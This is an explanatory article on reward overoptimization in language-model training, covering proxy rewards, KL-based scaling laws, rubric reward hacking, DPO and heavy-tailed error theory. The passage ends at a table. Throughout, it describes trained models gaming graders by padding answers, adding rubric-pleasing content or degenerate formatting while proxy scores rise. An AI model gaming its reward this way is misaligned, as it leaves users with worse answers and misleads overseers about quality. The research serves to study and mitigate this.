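# How much optimization different reward signals withstand before they break down

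## Proxy rewards, optimization pressure and how breakdown is measured

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further with a reward, a number meant to track how good each answer is. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Almost every score stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether medical advice is sound. Training on the score tends to improve the answers at first, but if it goes on long enough, the score often keeps rising while the answers get worse. The amount of training it takes to reach that point differs greatly between rewards and also depends on the details of the training.

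Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) documented one such turn in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions, and had GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, grade every answer against a checklist for that question. As an outside test, they used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria by physicians. The HealthBench score climbed to 0.293 at training step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, although GPT-4o-mini's grades kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. The checklists are a likely explanation, though the evidence is correlational. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something (a fact, a disclaimer, a piece of formatting), and under 9% covered errors or material that should be absent. An answer could therefore gain points by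 adding material, and over training the answers grew much longer and made more false claims.

A reward for brevity can also improve quality at first and then reduce it. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model whose reward subtracted points for length. The quality of its queries rose from 65.5% to 72.8% while its written reasoning shrank from a median of 52 tokens to 6. With further training, the reasoning almost disappeared and quality fell to 64.8%, slightly below its starting level.

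### The basic terms

The *policy* is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The *reference policy* is the model before optimization. Training maximizes the *proxy reward*, which in the medical case was GPT-4o-mini's grade. The *true reward* is the quality that the proxy stands for. It can't be measured directly, so experiments substitute a stronger measure than the proxy, called a "gold" reward. *Overoptimization* is the regime in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that optimizing against a model of human preferences first improved summaries and then made them worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

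*Reward hacking* is narrower. It means that the policy scores well by exploiting a specific flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the proxy reward as a sum:

proxy reward = true reward + bias + noise

Wang and colleagues define hacking as occurring when the average bias term grows during training while the average true reward stays flat or falls. The *onset* of hacking is the training step at which it becomes established, and identifying that step requires a threshold. They planted known biases in a grader so that they could see the bias term separately, then found the first step at which both the bias term and the share of high-scoring outputs with the planted feature passed set levels. They tried twelve pairs of levels and used the most frequent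 result as the onset. For a bias toward one output format, the candidates ranged from step 301 to step 443, so an onset figure means little without its threshold.

Models most often exploit a reward by writing longer answers, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Human raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness, so a reward that imitates their choices also gives longer answers higher scores.

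Most proxy rewards belong to one of these kinds:

- A verifiable reward comes from a rule or program, such as a match with a known answer or a suite of tests.
- A reward model is a neural network that has learned from comparisons to predict which output people prefer.
- An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt to score outputs, often against a written list of criteria, or rubric; *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, concludes that such judges err mostly by accepting too much.
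- A self-generated reward comes from the policy's own outputs or probabilities, with no outside grader.
- A composite reward is one training signal built from several component rewards.

### Two ways of applying pressure

*Best-of-n* draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy reward and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's weights. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever the proxy scores highly, including outputs it overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge". With n = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of debris. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

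*Reinforcement learning* changes the policy itself. It samples outputs, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. It repeats this for hundreds of steps, each starting from the policy the previous step produced, so small changes accumulate.

Many recent experiments use GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for one prompt and scores each output by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes outputs with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update goes.

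### KL divergence

To compare amounts of pressure, one needs a measure of how far the policy has moved. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* from the reference policy. For each output, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probability, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

KL = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and the sum runs over all outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a model can give only three answers, and training shifts probability from A to C:

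| Output | Reference policy | Trained policy | Contribution in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.183 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) = 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.458 |

The total is 0.275 nats. It would be zero if training had left the policy unchanged. A policy that always answered C would reach ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats, the maximum in this example.

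Best-of-n has a convenient formula:

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

Let u be the share of the reference policy's probability that falls on outputs with a lower proxy reward than a given output. For one random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the highest-reward output of n draws, the density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this second density, which equals ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n.

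The formula gives 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.219 − 0.960 = 2.26 nats for n = 25, and 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. The result grows slowly with n. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, which is sixty times 1,000 but raises the result only from about 6 nats to about 10.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), though many papers have treated it as exact. In the three-answer model, if C has the highest reward and A the lowest, best-of-4 picks C with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, and the exact divergence is 0.56 nats, compared with the formula's 0.64. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91, but the true value cannot exceed 1.61. The formula is close to exact when n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice, or more precisely when n² times the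 probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Paragraphs of free text usually meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers do not. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives matching bounds for several other measures of divergence.

### Four gauges of pressure

KL divergence is a good measure of optimization within one method, but not between methods. Gao and colleagues found smooth curves of gold reward against KL, and a *KL budget*, a cap on the divergence a procedure may use, relies on that regularity. In their experiments, however, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain, and also more to reach the same damage, so six nats represent different amounts of optimization in the two methods. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Under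 reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that growth may have nothing to do with the reward, since a policy can change in ways that raise KL without affecting either proxy or gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while raising KL only slightly.

The proxy score is a better common scale. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the proxy and gold rewards and then peaked at a higher gold reward. But a proxy score has no universal zero point or unit, and it can saturate. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions three times, once with full rubrics and twice with a random part of the criteria left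 out at each step. Late in training, all three runs scored between 94.8% and 96.3% on the training reward, but their scores from a stronger judge on questions from outside the training set ranged from 50.4% to 57.4%.

Training steps are the easiest measure of optimization to record but the hardest to compare across experiments, because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate, the number of samples and the model. Gao and colleagues found that, over the same number of steps, their larger policy moved less far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than their smaller one. With a strong KL penalty, the divergence stopped growing while training continued.

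The number n has no counterpart in reinforcement learning, and increasing it may not change the result on a single prompt. In the riddle above, the tornado answer won at n = 100, 300 and 1,000.

### What stands in for the true reward

All of these measures go on the horizontal axis of a graph. The vertical axis needs a gold reward, and a finding of overoptimization can be no more reliable than that reward.

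To take thousands of measurements without paying for human ratings, Gao and colleagues treated a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxies on those labels. The gold model has its own flaws, however. At n = 30,000, the winning answer to the riddle described a pothole, and the gold model scored it above "A sponge". *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar design and describes its gold evaluator as a "learned anchor" rather than an independent measure of human writing quality.

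Other teams grade with a stronger judge than the one used in training. Yang and colleagues trained against GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs twenty times as much, grade the same answers to questions from outside the training set. They argue that a constant bias in the stronger judge would shift all its scores up or down equally, so it could not make them fall while the proxy score rises. They acknowledge that this argument fails if the judge's errors change as the policy changes, so they also inspected the outputs and found that answers from late in training were full of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies to guard against the quirks of any one judge. When measuring hacking, they counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

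A proxy reward and the gold reward used to check it can share a bias, which hides the breakdown. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward model that favoured length. By step 60 the policy was filling the 1,024-token limit, and its answers ended up averaging 710 words, against 194 for the untrained model. GPT-4, as judge, rated the trained model higher than the untrained one (3.99 against 3.59 out of 5), so the run would count as a success if GPT-4 were the gold reward. Human raters scored the trained model lower (2.55 against 3.21). The human sample was small (150 prompts, rated by four of the paper's authors, who could not see which model had written each answer), but the gap is wide.

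Benchmarks can diverge just as sharply. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO against a reward model. Qwen's answers at least doubled in length, and its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 on Arena-Hard but fell from 40.1 to 33.9 on AlpacaEval.

Even an imperfect second judge is far better than none. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes runs in which the text decays into loops while the reward stays flat or climbs, KL rises, and only the held-out judge's score falls.

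### Learning speed, turning point and rate of decline

People who call a reward robust or fragile can easily conflate three properties. The first is how fast the policy learns the reward, which shows in the slope of the proxy reward. The second is the amount of optimization pressure at which the true reward peaks. If pressure is measured by the proxy score, the peak is at the *proxy point*, the score beyond which raising the proxy lowers the true reward. The third is how fast quality falls after the peak.

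Learning speed alone is a poor guide to the other two. *What Broke & Why* describes policies that learn a reward for correct formatting perfectly while their accuracy stays at zero. The turning point can move even when the task stays the same. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger judge, the score was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

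Two rewards can reach their peak gold scores at nearly the same point in training and then decline at very different rates, so stopping late can do much more harm with one than with the other. In Yang and colleagues' runs with full rubrics, the gold score peaked near step 240 on medical questions and near step 200 on science questions. Over steps 400 to 600, the medical score averaged 3 points below its peak of 31.2%, a loss of about a tenth, while the science score averaged 17 points below its peak of 67.5%, a loss of about a quarter. Leaving out half the science criteria at random barely changed when the score peaked, but it reduced the drop by step 600 from 21.5 points to 16.4. These are single runs, so the exact figures could change if the runs were repeated.

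## The rise and fall of true reward as optimization increases

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to their best-of-n curves of gold reward against KL divergence and another to their reinforcement learning curves. Each formula has two constants, and anyone who measures them for a particular reward can calculate the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks, the height of the peak and the rate of decline after it. Several teams later repeated or extended the experiment.

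### The original experiment

The policies were GPT-3 models, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, that had already learned to follow instructions by imitating human-written answers. In each pair of answers, Gao and colleagues always labeled the one that the gold model scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no random errors. They set aside a tenth of the comparisons for validation. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team dropped two smaller ones that did little better than guessing.

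They then optimized against each proxy, both with best-of-n and with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that clips its updates as GRPO does. The main runs had no KL penalty. To make the results comparable, they shifted and scaled the gold reward so that the reference policy's answers averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means the answers are on average half a standard deviation better than before optimization.

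### The two formulas

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gold reward. The formulas are:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α describes the gain from optimization and β the loss that builds up with distance. The constants differ between the two methods, even for the same reward model. Under best-of-n, α is the curve's initial slope. Under reinforcement learning, it is the gold reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero.

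The formula uses a square root because early gains grow in proportion to d, not to KL. Suppose the gold rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Shifting the whole curve up by δ gives a KL of δ²/(2σ²) nats, so a policy with a given KL can gain σ√(2·KL), or about 1.41σd. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that this is the largest possible gain if the rewards follow a bell curve. Real rewards fit that assumption only roughly. The gold scores were skewed on all four prompts they examined.

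To find the peak under best-of-n, set the slope of the curve to zero. The slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d* = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β).

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which one caption in the original paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score. The whole gain is gone when α − βd = 0, at twice the peak's distance and four times its KL.

Under reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β. It reaches zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

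d* = exp(α/β − 1), with height βd*.

At the peak, α − β ln d equals β, which gives the height. Here the gain falls to zero when ln d = α/β, at 2.72 times the distance of the peak and about 7.4 times its KL.

Because of the exponential, the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 0.6, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 55 and raises its height from 0.82 to 1.48. The same change under best-of-n moves the peak only from 1 nat to 2.25. A modest error in measuring β can therefore put the predicted reinforcement learning peak far from the true one.

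The reinforcement learning formula is useful around the peak and beyond it, but not for the first steps of training, when d is near zero. As d shrinks, −β ln d grows without limit, so the curve starts with an infinite slope, which is impossible in a real training run. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) makes the starting slope finite, but Gao and colleagues found that this version extrapolated much worse. They also tried replacing ln d with a power of d. This required a third constant, and the best fits used a small power, which gives nearly the same curve as the logarithm.

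Gao and colleagues tested their formula for best-of-n more strictly than their formula for reinforcement learning. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the new measurements matched the prediction. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the constants to the early part of each curve and checked them against the rest, but they had already seen whole curves when they chose the formula.

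"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. At high KL, the proxy reward grew roughly linearly with d (the square root of the KL divergence), but the fits consistently underestimated it. The paper's formulas for the gold reward therefore predict the KL at which the gold reward peaks, but not the proxy score at that point.

### Two rewards with the same start

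Suppose two hypothetical rewards are optimized with best-of-n. Both have α = 0.6, but the more robust one has β = 0.1 and the less robust one has β = 0.2.

| n (approximate) | KL in nats | d | Gold reward, β = 0.1 | Gold reward, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 25 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.90 | 0 |
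| 570,000 | 12.25 | 3.5 | 0.88 | −0.35 |

Optimizing the sturdier reward raises the gold reward to a peak of 0.90 at 9 nats, or n of about 22,000. Optimizing the fragile one raises it to a peak of 0.45 at 2.25 nats, or n of about 25. By 9 nats that gain is gone, and further selection makes the answers worse than the reference policy's.

At n = 2 the two rewards differ by only 0.02, which a small test would miss. Finding out which reward withstands more optimization requires optimizing against both much further.

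The table also shows that a small overshoot under best-of-n reduces true reward only slightly. Near the peak, the loss is β(d − d*)², and d grows very slowly with n. With the fragile reward, going from n = 25 to n = 50 lowers true reward by about 0.01 from its peak of 0.45, while going to n = 1,400 lowers it by 0.20.

### What moves the curve

The size of the reward model has a strong and regular effect. With the policy and the amount of data held fixed, Gao and colleagues found that both best-of-n constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count, and that β fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size, so only β changed. Because the trends are regular, measurements of a few small reward models can be used to predict the peak for a larger one. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects answers drifting away from those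 the proxy learned from, in which case a proxy with a lower β would cope better with unfamiliar answers.

The more recent *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also found that a larger grader helped. Policies wrote short stories, a language model judge picked the better of two, and training made the winner more likely. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, and its choices determined each policy's Elo rating, a type of score used to rank chess players. With judges that answered directly, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points. The gains continued even when the judge had 14 billion parameters and the policy only 4 billion. The estimate comes from one run each of a handful of size combinations.

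More comparison data also raises the gold reward, but Gao and colleagues saw little benefit below about 2,000 comparisons. A reward model that guesses has a validation loss of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.686, and four passes over the same data lowered it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so the limit was the amount of data, not the amount of training. Larger reward models needed almost as much data as small ones to pass the 2,000-comparison threshold, though Gao and colleagues warn that other internal results contradicted this. They found no clean formula linking α and β to the amount of data, as they had for model size.

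Aouad and colleagues addressed that gap with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and recorded the highest gold reward each reached with n up to 8,192. This peak grew with the number of comparisons, M, in line with √(ln M). By that formula, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

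The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and ln M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better. √(ln M) had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies. The fits start at 600 comparisons and are close enough to suggest that more data helps newer models even below 2,000. But the team added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest set covered just two prompts. Some of the improvement may come from the wider range of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

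A reward model's validation loss can't replace these experiments, because it doesn't reliably show which of several similar models will best withstand optimization. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and data, and found weak support for this. But Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models of the same size on the same data, changing only the random seed, and found that the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The losses differed only slightly, so larger differences might still predict how well a model withstands optimization.

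### Does the size of the policy matter?

Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and found that the larger policy exploited the reward's flaws hardly any sooner. It started from better answers and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

Later results on policy size are mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, policies were trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before it chooses. Gold ratings peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies, around step 320 for the 4-billion policy, and around step 130 for the 8-billion policy. With a judge that answered directly, larger policies simply reached higher gold ratings. This experiment located peaks by training step, whereas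 Gao and colleagues used KL, so both findings could be true if the largest policy changed faster per step.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares policies by KL. Its training method rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied instead of for staying close to the reference policy. A 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL levels where models of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not collapse. The middle-sized model was the most fragile, which suggests that policy size has no fixed effect on the turning point and that a peak measured on one policy may not carry over to another.

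### Training directly on preferences

The same rise and fall appears in methods that have no separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. It adjusts the policy to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, with both probabilities measured against the reference policy. In effect, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy being trained and its probability under the reference policy. The policy doesn't write new answers for a grader to score during training, so it has no obvious grader to exploit.

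Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same pairs but different loss functions. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries. For each method and size, they tried seven settings of the coefficient that holds the policy near the reference policy. They used GPT-4, rather than a gold reward model, to compare the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset.

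With all three methods, the share of comparisons the model won rose and then fell as KL grew. Under loose constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL and began to decline almost at once. IPO was less prone to overoptimization, and with the largest model it showed little or none.

The effect of size may be consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues, although it appears to contradict them. In these methods the policy's own probabilities act as the reward, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model. Given those results, we would expect a weak reward model to break down early.

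Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement learning formula to GPT-4 win rates instead of the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, and that is the shape of the best-of-n formula. Their data support the square root of KL as the right scale, but don't show which of the two formulas is better.

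These methods can go wrong even without a grader because a limited set of pairs leaves most answers unconstrained. Suppose the possible answers are A, B and C, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. The data contain one pair in which A beats B, one in which B beats A, and none that include C. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, even if C is nonsense. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved a good deal of probability to sequences absent from the data.

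They also measured how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward. Length was a much stronger predictor in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and a stronger predictor at every model size when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or little room to change relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad ones.

Length was one of several things the policy could exploit, and correcting for it did not remove the rise and fall in true reward. With a length penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model won more often in comparisons that controlled for length. But it still overoptimized, perhaps more than it did without the penalty, and over part of the KL range it did worse than the version without the penalty.

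### How far the curves have held

Coste and colleagues repeated the original experiment with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They found the same trends with reward model size and data, though they did not refit the formulas. The decline under best-of-n was hard to see up to n = 12,500, the largest value they tested, until they flipped a quarter of the preference labels at random. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator of human feedback, showed the same dependence on noisy labels. Gao and colleagues had seen a decline with clean labels, so the point where true reward starts to fall depends on the particular models as well as on the method.

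True reward can still fall steeply with newer models. In one run from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the policy and the reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold rating fell from its peak of 803 to 501. On the Elo scale, that drop means the gold evaluator would prefer the earlier policy in about 85% of comparisons. The final gold rating is noisy, since it was 577 ten steps earlier, but the drop from the peak is far larger than that change.

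The pattern also appears in human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares checkpoints from ordinary PPO training. People rated the policy better after 79 steps and much worse after 158, while the proxy reward kept rising. The two checkpoints show that the ratings turned downward, but they are too few to fit a curve.

Earlier human ratings also support using the proxy score to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that people rated best-of-n and PPO summaries similar in quality when their average proxy reward was the same. The paper also used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to select summaries by ROUGE, an automatic count of the words a summary shares with a reference text. Selecting by ROUGE produced worse summaries than selecting by the learned reward models, and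 quality began to decline at a much smaller n.

True reward often rises and then falls when the proxy is imperfect, but not always. If a proxy gives every answer one point too many, it still ranks them correctly, and selecting by it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) that allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The best-of-n formula can produce all four, depending on the signs of α and β. If both are positive, the gold reward rises and then falls. If α is positive and β is zero or negative, it keeps rising. If α is negative, it falls from the start, and it later recovers if β is also negative.

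The general shape therefore has much wider support than the formulas. Rafailov and colleagues applied the reinforcement learning formula to a different kind of training, and Aouad and colleagues added the effect of data without refitting α and β. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* offers no fit against KL, because its stored KL values had been smoothed in a way the team could not fully reconstruct. Constants from any one of these experiments cannot safely replace measurements on a new reward.

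Gao and colleagues also caution that their formulas may not extrapolate to models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, because the policies they tested were too weak to do so.

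## How the pattern of a reward's errors sets its tolerance

How much optimization a reward model withstands depends on how large its errors are and which outputs they affect. Developers usually judge reward models by *accuracy*, the share of output pairs in which the model gives the better output the higher score. Accuracy ignores both, so it is a poor guide to how much optimization a reward will withstand. For example, three proxies can each rank 75% of pairs correctly but respond differently to optimization. The first adds just enough random noise to the true reward to lower its accuracy to 75%. Optimizing against it brings smaller gains than its scores suggest, but no decline. The second ranks the better half of outputs correctly and the worse half backwards, and it works almost as well as a perfect proxy. The third ranks the worse half correctly and the better half backwards. As optimization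 against it increases, true reward rises a little and then falls back to where it began.

### Independent noise

Let X be the true reward of an output and Z an error unrelated to X, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Some outputs with a high proxy reward are good, and others were lucky with the error. When X and Z both follow bell curves, Gao and colleagues show that the two contribute in proportion to their variances:

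expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Gains are measured from the average output. If Var(X) = 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, the fraction is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the noise variance is 1, the fraction is 1/2 = 0.5. Raising the proxy reward by 2 points therefore raises the true reward by 1.6 points in the first case and 1 point in the second.

| Noise variance | Pairs ranked correctly | True gain per point of proxy gain | Largest true gain at 2 nats |
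|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.5 | 1.41 |

The last column uses the bell-curve limit from the previous section, under which 2 nats of KL can raise the proxy by at most two of its standard deviations. Even when the noise is as large as the signal, optimization achieves 71% of the gain a perfect reward would give at the same KL.

The fraction is positive for any amount of noise, so true reward always rises with the proxy. Noise of this kind makes optimization less productive but can't make it harmful, so the declines that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause.

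To explain the declines in their curves, Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways a measure fails once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Independent noise is the *regressional* type. In the *extremal* type, optimization pushes outputs into a range where the proxy no longer tracks quality. In the *causal* type, the proxy relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but lengthening an answer doesn't make it informative. In the *adversarial* type, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues expect causal failures to look like noise in their curves, and they attribute the declines mainly to the extremal type.

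### Rare but enormous errors

The noise formula assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens without that assumption. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns have heavy tails. A tail that isn't heavy is called *light*, like that of a bell curve.

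Their central theorem concerns a reference policy whose outputs have heavy-tailed proxy rewards. For any target, however high, and any KL budget above zero, however small, some policy reaches that average proxy reward within that budget. To build one, pick a high threshold t. With probability 1/t, the new policy draws from the outputs that score above t, and otherwise it draws from the rest as before. This raises the average proxy reward by about 1 point or more. (Replacing 1/t with c/t raises it by about c points or more.)

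Suppose a policy is changed by raising the probability of outputs that score above t to 1/t. The KL divergence from the original policy depends on how rare those outputs were. With a heavy tail, where the original probability of a score above t is 1/t³, the divergence is 0.08 nats at t = 100 and 0.002 nats at t = 10,000. With a light tail, where that probability is e⁻ᵗ, it is 0.94 nats at t = 100 and approaches 1 nat as t grows. A policy with a heavy-tailed reward can therefore produce an absurdly overrated output on rare occasions, behave normally otherwise, and stay within almost any KL limit.

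If the true reward has a light tail, it gains nothing from this, because a tiny KL divergence can then change its average only slightly, as Kwa and colleagues also prove. They call the outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", and it doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward. But they prove only that such policies exist, and they think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to produce other policies.

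The true reward of the best policy provably grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. Tails also matter when one keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its starting value if the independent error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed.

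To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked close to a bell curve, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would use about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

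These tests suggest light-tailed errors but aren't conclusive, since the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts and the team tested only two models. A reward confined to a fixed range, such as a pass-or-fail test or a rubric score between 0 and 1, rules out heavy tails, so a KL budget limits the damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows that if all errors lie within a range of width M, a KL divergence of d nats can widen the average gap between proxy and true reward by at most M√(d/2). This limit is a fifth of M at 0.08 nats but reaches M at 2 nats, where it no longer helps.

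If real reward models have light-tailed errors, the declines in quality from optimizing against them must come from errors that depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues draw this conclusion about Gao and colleagues' results, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open reward models.

Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward and still does harm. True rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for outputs with a true reward below −1 or above 1, and it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to all the others. Keeping only outputs with a proxy reward above 1 gives an average true reward of 0.74. A threshold of 2 lowers the average to 0.57, and a threshold of 4 lowers it to 0.32, because nearly all the outputs that pass are mediocre ones with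 large positive noise. As the threshold rises further, the average slowly climbs toward 1, not toward 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because outputs with a true reward just below 1 need the least noise to pass.

### A common error and a rare one

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses a model with only five possible outputs, which makes it easy to calculate the effect of an error's location.

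| Output | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

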